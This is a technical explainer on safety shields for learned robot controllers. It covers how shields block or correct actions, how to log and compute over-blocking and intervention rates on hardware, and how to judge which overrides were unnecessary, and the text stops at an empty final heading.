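# Measuring over-blocking and intervention rates of safety shields on physical robots

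## What a shield does on a robot and why it may block too much

A safety shield is a software component between a learned robot policy and the robot's motors. The policy, usually a neural network, turns sensor readings into an action, such as a joint velocity, a steering angle or a push of the gripper. The shield checks each proposed action against a model of the robot and its surroundings, and changes or replaces the action if it could lead to harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. Control engineers call much the same component a "safety filter". Shields are attractive because their protection does not depend on how good the policy is, and engineers can often prove properties of a small shield that nobody can prove of a large network.

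A proof that a shield keeps a robot safe does not show that the robot can still do its work. A shield can override safe actions, and this is easy to miss because the robot doesn't crash but only moves more slowly or stops short of its target. Engineers often build and tune shields in simulation, and the shields tend to block more safe actions when moved to a real robot.

### The loop of policy, shield and robot

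A robot acts in control steps, commonly tens or hundreds per second. At each step, the sensors give an estimate of the robot's state, the policy proposes an action, and the shield checks it. The robot then executes either the proposed action or a different one. If it executes a different one, the step counts as an override.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) divides every shield into a monitor, a fallback and an intervention scheme. The monitor tests the proposed action. The fallback is a strategy for keeping the robot safe, such as braking to a stop. The intervention scheme determines what the robot does when the action fails the test.

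In one common design, the monitor simulates one step of the proposed action, followed by the fallback. If the simulated robot stops without hitting anything, the real robot may take the action, because it will still have a safe fallback at the next step. If the simulated robot hits something, the real robot executes the fallback that passed the test one step earlier. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) uses this scheme for a six-joint arm that works near people. Its shield computes the region the arm could occupy while it brakes and the region the people could occupy in that time, and requires that the two never overlap.

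The look-ahead matters because the robot is in danger well before it collides. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed. So a hazard is a proposed action after which no control could guarantee the robot's safety, even though the robot may touch nothing for another second.

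### Removing, replacing and projecting

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields by what they do to the action. Here φ(s, a) is 1 if the shield can verify that action *a* is safe in state *s*, and 0 otherwise.

A masking shield removes every action with φ = 0 before the policy chooses. This makes overrides hard to count, because the policy never proposes a forbidden action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) counts an interference at every step where the shield has removed the action the policy would otherwise have taken. To find those steps, an engineer has to run the unmasked policy alongside the masked one.

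A replacement shield lets the policy choose freely. The robot executes the chosen action *a* if φ(s, a) = 1 and a substitute ψ(s) if not. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual substitutes: doing nothing, braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the policy itself rates highest. Their software lets the user choose among them. If no action passes the test, the shield falls back on the least risky ones. The substitute can have drawbacks. Thumm and colleagues point out that sudden braking is unpleasant for people nearby and hard on the machine, and that recovering from a full stop takes time.

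At each step, a projection shield finds the allowed action closest to the proposed one by solving a small optimisation problem, which minimises the distance between *a* and a candidate *â* subject to φ(s, â) = 1. Many robots do this with a control barrier function, a function *h* of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The shield limits how fast *h* may fall, and the limit tightens as *h* approaches zero.

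Suppose a shield limits a robot's approach speed to *h* metres per second, where *h* is the distance to a standing person minus half a metre. At one metre from the person, the limit is 0.5 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.8 m/s, the shield reduces it to 0.5 m/s. A small robot that can stop within a few centimetres could have driven at 0.8 m/s for another control step and still stopped in time, so the override was unnecessary even though the shield worked as its designer intended.

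### From a rule to a set of allowed actions

Shields from computer science often start from a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time. For example, a cart on a straight track might have the rule "never enter the marked zone while a person is in it", written G(person → ¬enter), where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". The cart moves at 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and can change its speed by one per step. At each step, a camera detects whether the zone is occupied before the cart moves.

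Alshiekh and colleagues give a procedure that turns such a rule into a shield, and on the cart it runs as follows.

1. Translate the rule into an automaton, a machine with a few states that reads events one by one. Here two states are enough, "fine" and "broken". The machine passes to "broken" if the cart enters on a step when the camera reports a person.
2. Write a coarse model of the world, which they call an abstraction. It holds the number of free cells before the zone and the cart's speed, and it lets a person step in or out at any moment.
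3. Combine the two into a game. The environment chooses whether a person is there, and the controller chooses the speed.
4. Work backwards from the broken states and strike out every state from which the environment can force a break. Only one goes: zero free cells at speed 2. Braking as hard as possible leaves speed 1, which carries the cart over the line. From every other state the cart can avoid this one, so the rest form the winning region.
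5. Allow an action if it does not break the rule now and leads into the winning region whatever the person does.

The result is a small table of allowed speeds, subject to what the cart can reach in one step.

| Free cells before the zone | Person in the zone | Zone empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 or more | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

In the entry for two free cells and an empty zone, the shield forbids speed 2 because the cart would reach the line too fast to stop if somebody stepped in at that instant. But if people in the actual hall need several steps to walk from the door to the zone, and the camera watches that stretch of floor, the cart could safely go at full speed. The shield then overrides a safe action because the abstraction leaves out the walk.

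Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way interferes as little as possible, but only relative to the abstraction. It blocks an action if the rule could then be broken in any world consistent with the model. In their example, a water tank holds 100 litres, and its valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds while up to two litres per second flow in. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the real pump never delivers more than one litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe, but the shield would still block it.

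Shields can also enforce rules that do more than prevent harm. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) enforce tasks with deadlines, such as periodic recharging, though so far only in simulation. Under such a rule, the shield can override an action that endangers nobody and would only have made the robot late.

### Permissiveness

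*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) formally defines how much a shield allows. A shield allows a policy if it leaves all of that policy's choices unchanged. Shield B is more permissive than shield A if B allows every policy that A allows, and at least one more. Cano and colleagues state the same idea in terms of the paths a system can take.

Permissiveness orders shields only partially, so some pairs can't be ranked. For example, one shield may permit fast driving in open space and forbid all contact, while another permits gentle contact and forbids fast driving. Counting overrides on one task ranks them only for that task.

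For a rule that must never be broken, *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) gives the construction of the most permissive shield, which is unique and allows an action wherever any valid shield for the rule allows it. Hsu and colleagues describe the counterpart for robots with continuous motion, a filter that overrides only actions that would take the robot out of its largest possible safe set. They wrote that, as of 2023, the standard numerical method for computing that set worked for no more than six continuous state variables. A six-joint arm has twelve, an angle and a velocity for each joint. Shields on such robots therefore use a smaller safe set, or a learned approximation without the same guarantee.

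Rules that tolerate some risk are even harder to enforce without over-blocking. Suppose a robot may fail with probability at most one half, and it is equally likely to enter either of two corridors. Each corridor offers a safe action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one corridor meets the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield has information only about the corridor the robot is in. If it allows the fatal action in both corridors, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a policy that met the limit. Heck and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and leave every acceptable policy alone.

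A classical shield forbids all avoidable risk, so it can block far more actions than a risk limit requires. Heck and colleagues used a computed model of a slippery corridor with a pit (no hardware involved) and gave a reward-seeking agent a risk limit of 20%. Without a shield, the agent fell in with probability 12.5%, which was already within the limit. The classical shield allowed 2% of the agent's actions, while a shield they built from logged behaviour allowed 96.8% and still guaranteed the limit.

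### Hazard or safe, overridden or passed

A shield's permissiveness is defined over all possible policies, and nobody can test all of those on a physical robot. A log of proposed actions can be collected, and each action in it falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it was safe and whether the shield blocked it.

| | Shield overrides the action | Shield lets the action pass |
|---|---|---|
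| Proposed action is a hazard | necessary override | missed hazard |
| Proposed action is safe | unnecessary override | correct pass |

The over-blocking rate is the share of safe proposed actions that the shield overrides. Suppose a policy proposes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are hazards, and the shield overrides 199 of the hazards and 490 safe actions. The over-blocking rate is 490 out of 9,800, or 5%, but 71% of all overrides (490 out of 689) are unnecessary.

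Krasowski and colleagues explain why a provably safe shield makes only one kind of error. The actions it can verify are a subset of the safe actions, so it may reject a safe action but never accepts a dangerous one. This holds as long as the model covers everything the real robot can do. Otherwise, the shield can also accept dangerous actions.

The cells also depend on the policy. In the larger of two simulated drone-delivery models, the same classical shield from Heck and colleagues allowed 16% of a reward-seeking agent's actions and 98.7% of the actions of an agent trained to prefer safe choices.

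### What changes on hardware

A shield has to keep the robot safe under every error its designer allows for. Hsu and colleagues combine these errors, including wind, motor wear, modelling mistakes and sensor noise, into a single disturbance with a bounded range. Widening the range can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it. In simulation the range can be close to zero, because the simulator and the shield may use the same equations. On a real robot the range must cover how the machine actually behaves, and measuring that range takes substantial work.

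Sensor noise makes the cart's shield stricter. Suppose the cart may be one cell closer to the zone than the camera reports. With a person in the zone, the shield now allows full speed only at a reported distance of at least four cells instead of three, and the cart must stand still when the camera reports it one cell from the line. With the zone empty, the shield forbids speed 2 at reported distances of two and three cells, instead of only at two.

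Delay has a similar effect. A robot moving at 1 m/s with a lag of 0.1 seconds between sensing and acting travels ten centimetres past the position its shield uses, so the margin has to grow by that much. Thumm and colleagues include both measurement error and delay in the regions their shield checks. They also report that a shield is less restrictive if it runs more often than the policy does, which a slow onboard computer can prevent.

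Contact is probably the worst case for over-blocking. If the robot's model leaves out contact, the push of a table against the gripper counts as a disturbance. A disturbance bound wide enough to cover that push is far too wide when the arm is moving through free air.

Some of the added overrides are necessary. A real cart with worn brakes has more hazards than a simulated one, so a good shield should override it more often. A higher override count on hardware therefore does not show whether the shield has become too cautious.

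### The robot that never moves

Hsu and colleagues note that a safe set is easy to find in a static environment because a robot that never moves stays free of collisions, though some customers may find it useless. They recall the "freezing robot" problem of early social navigation and prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe merge. All of these machines would score well if judged only by their number of collisions.

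Like a low number of collisions, a low number of overrides is not enough to judge a shield by. In simulated tests in 2023, Thumm and colleagues subtracted a small penalty from the agent's reward each time the shield stepped in. A penalty of 0.01 changed nothing. At 0.1, the agent learned to avoid triggering the shield above all else, and its performance on the task fell sharply. *Towards Responsible AI* describes the limiting case, a "transparent" shield that never interferes. Such a shield always exists, so zero overrides is as easy to reach as zero collisions, but a shield like this generally fails to keep the robot safe.

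## Logging overrides and choosing a rate to report

An engineer measures how often a shield intervenes by recording every control step on the robot, then counting the steps at which the shield changed the action. Two engineers can report different rates from the same recording if one divides by steps and the other averages over episodes, or if only one ignores negligible corrections. There is no common standard for these choices. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) surveyed safety in robot manipulation in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* and found its evaluation fragmented, with separate measures for safe completion, detection during a run, recovery and quality of contact.

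### What to record at each step

The log needs one row per control step, with at least these entries:

- the time and the episode number
- the proposed action, as it leaves the policy
- the shield's output, and separately the action the robot executed
- the shield's verdict (pass or override) and, if the shield solves an optimisation problem, whether the solver found an answer
- the number the shield compared with its threshold, such as a barrier value or a predicted distance, and the margin in force
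- the fallback used, if any

The log needs separate columns for the shield's output and the executed action because a robot seldom carries out a command exactly. In *SAFTER* (2026), each command passes through a lag and a size limit before the robot executes it, so the executed action approaches the proposed one only gradually, even when the shield is inactive. If the gap between them decays at a rate of ten per second and the robot acts ten times a second, 37% of the gap remains after one step. An engineer who compares only the proposed and executed actions would count that gap as an override, even though the shield did nothing.

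The solver's status can reveal shield failures that an override count misses. *LBA-CBF* (2026) compares an adaptive shield for small drones with several other shields. When the solver in one of those other shields found no safe command, the software sent the drone the original, unshielded command. Every collision among the other adaptive shields followed such a failure near an obstacle. The proposed and executed actions match at those steps, so comparing them shows no override.

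The proposed action also has to be logged at the level where the shield acts. *Shield-Loco* (2026) places a walking robot's shield above its walking policy. A planner proposes the next points of contact, and the shield simulates them over a short horizon and searches for other points if it predicts a violation. The walking policy then turns the chosen points into joint commands, which the shield does not change, so a log of joint commands would contain no overrides.

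Some shields change while the robot runs. Heck and colleagues describe an online version of their shield that blocks a risky choice the first time the policy makes it and can allow it from the next episode on, if the enlarged shield still meets the risk limit. Such a shield's override rate can fall over a day of testing even if the policy doesn't change, so the log should include the shield's version.

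### Four rates from one log

The log below is invented. A mobile robot drives 20 episodes on hardware at 10 control steps per second, with a time limit of 60 seconds.

| Episodes | Length of each | Override events in each | Overridden steps in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 s | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 50 s | 3 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 s | 1 | 20 |

In each of the last four episodes, the shield brakes the robot once, and it then stands still until time runs out. The full log has 8,000 steps, or 13.3 minutes, with 360 overridden steps in 20 events. Four common rates can be computed from this log.

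| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step rate | overridden steps ÷ all steps = 360 ÷ 8,000 | 4.5% |
| Mean of per-episode rates | each episode's overridden share, averaged over 20 episodes | 3.7% |
| Events per minute | 20 events ÷ 13.3 minutes | 1.5 |
| Share of episodes with any override | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |

The per-step rate is the share of running time in which the shield, not the policy, determined the action, so long episodes weigh more than short ones. The mean of per-episode rates weights every episode equally. With eight episodes at 0%, eight at 3.3% and four at 12%, it is about 3.7%. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) use this mean in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* and call it the intervention rate. The per-episode mean suits comparisons between runs because neighbouring steps are not independent, so twenty overridden steps in a row are closer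 to one observation than to twenty. An override can push a policy trained on human demonstrations into situations the demonstrations never covered, and the policy's next proposed action may then be worse, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out.

Neither rate distinguishes the four robots that got stuck from the four that needed one short correction and finished in 30 seconds. Both groups have a per-episode rate of 3.3%, since 20 of 600 steps is the same share as 10 of 300.

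Events per minute is roughly what a bystander would notice, but it's sensitive to how events start and stop. If the shield had overridden only every other step in one of the 20-step events, the number of overridden steps would have halved to 10, but the one event would have become ten. Merging events separated by a short gap can avoid this, as long as the report states the maximum gap.

The total number of steps needs as much care as the count of overrides. In hardware tests reported in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a shield on a full-size electric car modified the driver's command in 84.1% of the samples in which the car was moving. To apply the same rule to the invented log, suppose the shield braked each stuck robot 20 seconds into its episode, and braking took the two seconds of the override. Each robot then stood still for 38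 seconds. Leaving out those steps cuts the total to 6,480 and raises the per-step rate from 4.5% to 5.6%.

If a report gives the raw counts (360 of 8,000 steps, 20 events, 12 of 20 episodes), readers can calculate most of these rates. For the mean over episodes, they also need each episode's length and number of overridden steps, which fit in a small table.

### The size of the correction

All four rates treat a slight nudge and an emergency stop as the same thing. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, proposed measures that tell them apart. They write the correction at step *k* as

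c_k = R^½ (u_k^proposed − u_k^executed),

where *R* is a matrix of weights that makes the parts of the action comparable, for instance a steering angle in degrees and a motor torque in newton-metres. The total size of the corrections in a run is √(Σ‖c_k‖²), and the largest single ‖c_k‖ shows how abruptly the shield acted. *LBA-CBF* uses the sum of squares without the root.

Weights can hide which part of the action the shield changed. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) avoids them in an experiment with a human driver on an oval track, and plots the corrections to steering and torque separately. The shield acted mainly in turns and near the edges of the road. The direction of each correction is also worth recording, because a count of overrides doesn't show how often the shield steered against the driver. In the skidpad tests, when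 the car was close to the limit of what the shield could guarantee and the shield modified the steering, the applied steering pointed the same way as the driver's only 12% to 37% of the time.

A shield that makes the smallest possible correction at each step can still make a larger total correction over a run, because it may let the robot drive up to a limit and then need large corrections for a long time. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a shield that accepts a larger correction early, sometimes changing an action that is still admissible, to reduce the sum of all corrections. Such a shield could override more often but correct less in total.

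### Chattering and the rate of change of the inputs

Chattering is rapid switching between the policy's commands and the shield's. The policy drives the robot towards a limit, the shield drives it back, and the cycle repeats a moment later. The robot shakes, and the sudden commands can take it outside the conditions in which the engineers measured its behaviour, so the shield's guarantee may no longer hold.

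Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure chattering with the executed actions alone. They divide each change of the action by the length of a step, δt, and combine the results over the *K* steps of the run:

δu_k = R^½ (u_k − u_{k−1}) / δt

rate of change of the inputs = √(‖δu_1‖² + … + ‖δu_{K−1}‖²)

Suppose a robot takes velocity commands at 10 steps per second. A single stop from 0.5 m/s to zero gives 5 m/s². If the command flips between 0.5 m/s and zero at every step for two seconds, the 20 changes give 5 × √20, or about 22 m/s². An engineer can also compute the measure on a run without a shield and use the policy's own jerkiness as the baseline. The measure grows with the length of the run, so an engineer can divide it by √(K − 1) to compare runs of different lengths.

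The same work contains a hardware test in which override counts and chattering lead to opposite conclusions. A palm-sized Crazyflie drone had to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to either side, while the shield was meant to limit it to 0.75 metres. The action was a target position. One shield minimised the correction at the next step only, another minimised the corrections over the next ten steps, and a third worked one step ahead but also penalised every change of the command. Each was tested in five flights of 497 steps, and a step counted as corrected if the correction was at least 10% of the executed action.

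| Measured on hardware, 2023 | No shield | One step | One step, changes penalised | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of the inputs (m/s) | 2.59 | 30.26 | 15.86 | 6.18 |
| Mean number of corrected steps | – | 76 | 299.4 | 194.2 |
| Total size of corrections (m) | – | 2.96 | 2.67 | 2.03 |
| Largest correction (m) | – | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The one-step shield ranks best of the three by share of steps corrected, at 15% against 39% for the ten-step shield. But it made the drone swing back and forth near the limit by 16.3 centimetres on average, compared with 3.6 centimetres under the ten-step shield. The ten-step shield starts correcting earlier and more gently, so it corrects more steps but by a smaller total amount.

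The shield that penalised every change corrected 60% of the steps. In a simulated test with a fast but harmless path, it altered the commands, while the other two shields did not. So a high override count can come from early, gentle correction or from interference with safe behaviour, and telling these apart requires judging whether each override was necessary.

### Tolerances for shields that project

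*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) counts any difference between the proposed and the safe command as an intervention. This works if the shield leaves safe actions unchanged. A projection shield, however, runs every action through a numerical solver, and the result may differ from the proposed action in the sixth decimal place. Without a tolerance, its override rate could be close to 100%.

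The 10% tolerance in the drone test is relative to the size of the executed action, so it works poorly when that action is close to zero. If a robot proposes to creep forward at 1 mm/s and the shield outputs zero, the ratio of the correction to the executed action is infinite and the step counts as an override, although nobody could see the difference. If the shield slows a robot from 0.54 m/s to 0.50 m/s, the ratio is 8% and the step doesn't count. For robots whose fallback is to stop, a fixed tolerance in physical units, such as 0.02 m/s, is probably better.

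An engineer can choose a sensible tolerance by driving the robot in open space, where the shield has no reason to act, and setting the tolerance just above the differences that still appear in the log. Because the choice is partly a matter of taste, it helps to report the rate at two tolerances, such as the chosen one and one five times as large. If the two rates are far apart, most of the overrides are small.

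Shields that blend actions pose the same problem more sharply. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, mix the policy's action with that of a safe controller:

executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × safe action

The weight λ is 0 where the robot is clearly safe and 1 at the edge of the safe set. Between the two it follows a curve,

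λ = (e^{p(1−Δ)} − 1) / (e^p − 1),

where Δ is the remaining safety margin on a scale from 0 to 1 and *p* sets how late the curve rises. Halfway to the edge, with Δ = 0.5, λ is 27% for *p* = 2 and 0.7% for *p* = 10. A strict yes-or-no count would record an override at nearly every step in both cases. The average of λ over the run is more informative, and Cao and colleagues plot λ in this way. On a physical cart-pole, a cart that balances an upright pole, λ fell as the policy learned.

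### Shields that remove actions

With a masking shield, the proposed and executed actions always agree, so the log needs to list the actions removed at each step. Heck and colleagues show that any shield that corrects actions after they are proposed has an equivalent masking shield, which allows exactly the actions the correcting shield would leave unchanged. If the software doesn't supply the list of removed actions, an engineer can therefore reconstruct it by submitting each possible action to the correcting shield and recording which ones it changes.

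Suppose the cart from the earlier example has one free cell before the marked zone, and a person is in the zone. The mask removes full speed, one of three possible actions, so the removed share is 33%. But the mask changes what the cart does only if the policy would otherwise have chosen full speed.

A report that gives the share of actions the mask removed should also give the number of steps at which the mask removed the action the policy would have chosen. If the policy samples its actions at random, each step instead contributes the total probability that the unmasked policy gave to the removed actions. For example, if the mask removes only full speed, which the policy would have chosen with probability 0.7, the step adds 0.7 to the expected number of overrides. Computing this requires the probabilities from before the mask rescales them, but many programs keep only the rescaled ones.

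### The same shield with a different policy

An override rate depends on both the shield and the policy. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) gives an early example, with all experiments run in simulation. Its planner, POMCP, picks each move by simulating many possible futures from its current beliefs about things it can't observe directly. In one task, a mobile robot drives along a path of eight segments, each clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, and chooses a slow, medium or fast speed at each step. Driving fast earns more reward but risks a collision.

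The shield has a rule only for the fast speed. For instance, the robot may drive fast if it is at least about 90% sure that the segment is clear. The thresholds come from logs of the planner's runs. A belief that doesn't satisfy the rule still passes if it is close enough to one that does. Otherwise, the shield removes fast driving from the planner's options. Mazzi and colleagues count how often this changes the planner's decision.

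They then deliberately degraded the planner. One of its settings is the difference between the best and worst possible reward. If this value is too low, the planner stops exploring too soon and chooses poor moves.

| Planner setting (103 is correct) | Changed decisions in 100 simulated runs | Share of 3,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | 7 | 0.2% |
| 90 | 12 | 0.3% |
| 70 | 51 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 171 | 4.9% |

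The rate rose more than twentyfold as the planner got worse. But Mazzi and colleagues built a new shield for each setting from the logs of the planner with that setting, so the shield may have changed too. Their other task was a small game in which an agent listens for a tiger before it opens one of two doors. The number of changed decisions there rose from 0 to 4, 121 and 647 in 1,000 runs. The shielded agent still earned the same average reward, 3.702, with all four settings, which suggests that the four shields enforced practically the same behaviour and that the increase came mostly from the planner. The game's counts don't convert neatly into a per-step rate, since a run ends sooner if the agent opens a door without listening.

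In more recent experiments, Cao and colleagues kept the shield fixed while training policies on a simulated cart-pole. Near the limit, the shield hands control to a safe controller that holds the cart at the centre. The policies had to hold the cart at the centre, 0.1 metres away or 0.2 metres away. For the two off-centre goals, the intervention rate fell, then levelled off after about 20,000 training steps, because the policy's task kept pulling the cart away from the centre.

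Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, flew a real Crazyflie around a figure of eight, using the same kind of shield with policies trained in different ways. Policies trained with the shield in simulation reduced the rate of change of the inputs by up to 35% compared with a policy trained without a shield or any penalty for breaking the limits. A policy trained without a shield but with such a penalty was about as smooth as those trained with the shield. The same kind of shield can therefore chatter more with one policy than with another.

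A test can also make a high intervention rate inevitable. In one simulated task from Tabbara and colleagues, a robot arm has to stack coloured blocks in a given order, but its controller always reaches for the nearest free block, and the test places the wrong block nearest. The controller gets the order wrong every time unless the shield intervenes, so a low intervention rate would have suggested that the shield was missing errors. Over 50 scenes with three or four blocks, the rates ranged from 16% to 72%.

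### Permissiveness on paper

Some studies measure a shield without running a policy, by listing every combination of state and action in the shield's model and reporting the share the shield allows. This share and an override rate weight the combinations differently, so they need not sum to one.

Let b(s, a) be 1 if the shield blocks action *a* in state *s*, and 0 if it allows it. Let d(s, a) be the share of steps at which the robot is in state *s* and the policy proposes *a*. Then

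share allowed on paper = 1 − the plain average of b(s, a) over all combinations

per-step override rate = the sum of d(s, a) × b(s, a)

The cart's table of allowed speeds shows how much these can differ. With distances of zero to three cells, a person in the zone or not, and three speeds, there are 24 combinations, of which the shield allows 19, or 79%. On a longer track, with distances of zero to 19 cells, it allows 115 of 120, or 96%. The shield is just as strict near the zone, but the longer track adds cells where it allows every speed.

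If the cart spends half its time waiting at the edge of the zone for people to leave, while the policy keeps proposing to drive on, the per-step override rate is at least 50% on both the short and long tracks.

The skidpad tests show the same effect on hardware. The shield modified the driver's command 15% of the time in the tenth of samples where the car was safest by the shield's own measure, and 99% of the time close to the limit. The overall rate of 84.1% depends on how close to the limit the driver took the car, and this driver was deliberately driving dangerously. A cautious driver with the same shield would probably have had a much lower rate.

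With continuous actions, the calculated share of allowed actions also depends on the range of actions the engineer includes. Adding speeds that no policy would propose lowers the share, because the shield blocks most of them.

A count made from the shield's model covers places the robot hasn't been. If the model includes a narrow doorway where the only allowed action is to stand still, the count shows this before the robot drives there, whereas a log can show it only after the robot has got stuck.

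## Deciding which overrides were unnecessary

A log records when the shield acted, but not what would have happened otherwise, because the robot never carries out the action the shield replaced. If a robot brakes one metre from a table, the log looks the same whether the braking prevented a collision or the policy was about to turn away.

Running the same policy again without the shield doesn't show which overrides were unnecessary, because an override changes everything that follows it. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, point out that the new path may avoid some of the original violations and lead to others that would never have occurred. *Intervention-Robust VLA* describes how an override can take a policy into situations its demonstrations didn't cover, which has the same result. A shield can therefore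 cause hazards and then prevent them, and because those later overrides count as necessary, a disruptive shield can look more accurate than it is.

### What "unnecessary" means

Shi and colleagues call an intervention necessary if it prevents a violation of the safety rules, and unnecessary if no violation would have happened without it. Their definition depends on what the policy would have done next, whereas a hazard, as defined earlier, depends only on whether any control could still have kept the robot safe, so the two definitions can give different results.

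Suppose a robot drives towards a pillar at 1 m/s and can stop within half a metre. The shield brakes it two metres away. The policy would have driven into the pillar, so the override was necessary under the definition of Shi and colleagues. But the proposed action wasn't a hazard, since the shield could have waited another second and still stopped the robot. Now suppose the policy proposes taking a blind corner too fast to stop for a person, and nobody is there. That action is a hazard, although it would have done no harm.

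The hazard definition suits hardware better because it applies to one proposed action at a time, in the state where the policy proposed it, so the engineer doesn't have to guess how the rest of the episode would have gone.

### Replaying the moment in a simulator

The most direct way to label an override is to restore the logged state in a simulator and try the action there:

1. Place the robot, the objects and any people where the log has them.
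2. Apply the proposed action for one control step.
3. Apply the strongest fallback available, which may be a better one than the shield uses.
4. Repeat with other plausible values for friction, delay and the movement of people. If any run ends in a violation, label the action a hazard.

This takes little extra work once the simulator exists, but the log must contain the positions of objects and people as well as the robot's own state. It also tends to overcount hazards, because another manoeuvre might have worked where the fallback failed.

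A simulator can mislabel overrides if its parameters are wrong. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) judges manipulation actions by simulating them, and warns that the results can depend too heavily on the assumed parameters being close to the true ones. An engineer can mark an override as undecided if its label changes between two plausible friction values, and report the totals twice, counting the undecided cases first as necessary and then as unnecessary.

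Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, built a digital twin (a simulation matched to one real scene) for a robot arm that picks up sweets. They made it from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs. They then ran the policy in the twin about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to five centimetres, turning them by up to 30 degrees, or adding noise to the actions. About 40% of these attempts failed. Collecting as many failures on the real arm would have been slow and dangerous.

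The twin reproduces how the scene looks and how the arm moves, but not the physics of contact. It predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot. Labeling overrides with such a twin would mark some necessary ones as unnecessary, making the shield look more cautious than it is. Ahmed and Begum also call a state unsafe if the policy is likely to fail its task from there, so a dropped sweet counts the same as a collision.

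### The Aegis study

Shi and colleagues could count necessary interventions directly because they ran everything in simulation. Their method, Aegis (posted in 2024, revised in 2025), writes shields as very short programs. The shield for a small drone computes the command of a simple controller verified as safe, −0.48η − 1.29ω, where η is the tilt angle and ω the angular velocity. If the policy's command differs from this by more than 0.59, the shield replaces the policy's command.

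That test measures distance from a safe controller and not danger, so it is bound to override some harmless commands. How many depends on the threshold. Aegis searches for the threshold that minimises

log(V + 1) − N / (I + 1),

where V is the number of violations, N the number of necessary interventions and I the number of all interventions.

The Aegis paper compares its method with an older one, VRL, on eight simulated systems, including pendulums, a drone and self-driving cars, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps on each. Without a shield, the policies broke the safety rules in 7.9% of runs, and both methods reduced this to zero. Aegis intervened 313 times per system on average, compared with 473 for VRL. A summary box in the paper gives 384 for Aegis, but the counts for the eight systems average 313. The ratio of necessary to total interventions was on average 10.2% higher for Aegis.

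One version of the cart-pole accounts for 63% of the reduction, with the count falling from 1,941 to 1,133. On a platoon of four cars, the count fell from 18 to 17. The over-blocking rates are also very low for both methods. Even if all of VRL's interventions had been unnecessary, they would amount to about 0.01% of the five million steps per system.

The 79 violations per 1,000 unshielded runs and the 313 interventions don't refer to the same events, because the shielded systems followed different paths and met different hazards. Their ratio, 25%, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of interventions that were necessary.

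*VLSA* (2025) presents an unrelated safety filter, also called AEGIS, as an add-on for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The filter had the shortest episodes of the methods compared on a simulated benchmark, and *VLSA* takes this as proof that it avoids unnecessary movements. Short episodes are a good sign, but they don't show whether any particular override was needed.

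### Letting the robot carry out the action

On hardware, an engineer can run the shield without letting it intervene. The shield logs its verdict at every step while the robot follows the policy and a person stands by with a stop button. If the shield would have braked for a table but the robot passes it without trouble, the override would probably have been unnecessary. The robot may have avoided the table by luck, so a close pass still needs to be replayed in simulation.

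Silent testing requires a supervisor's full attention and only suits robots that a person can stop in time. Stopping the robot also hides what would have happened, just as a shield override does, so a nervous supervisor will hide many of the outcomes the test was meant to reveal.

Soft or dummy obstacles reduce the need for the button. An unshielded robot can drive towards a foam block or a cardboard figure, and whether it hits the obstacle shows whether the override was needed. The limit can also be virtual, as in the drone flights by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, where an unshielded drone could cross it without damage.

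Dummies are imperfect substitutes because a depth camera may register foam differently from a metal shelf, and a cardboard figure doesn't step forward or jump aside. Some hazards also involve no contact. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) deals with a robot that carries objects near a pair of battery terminals, and many of the hazardous events in its experiments occurred while there was still a gap. An engineer who relied on a contact sensor would have labelled those events safe.

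### Using recordings of real robots

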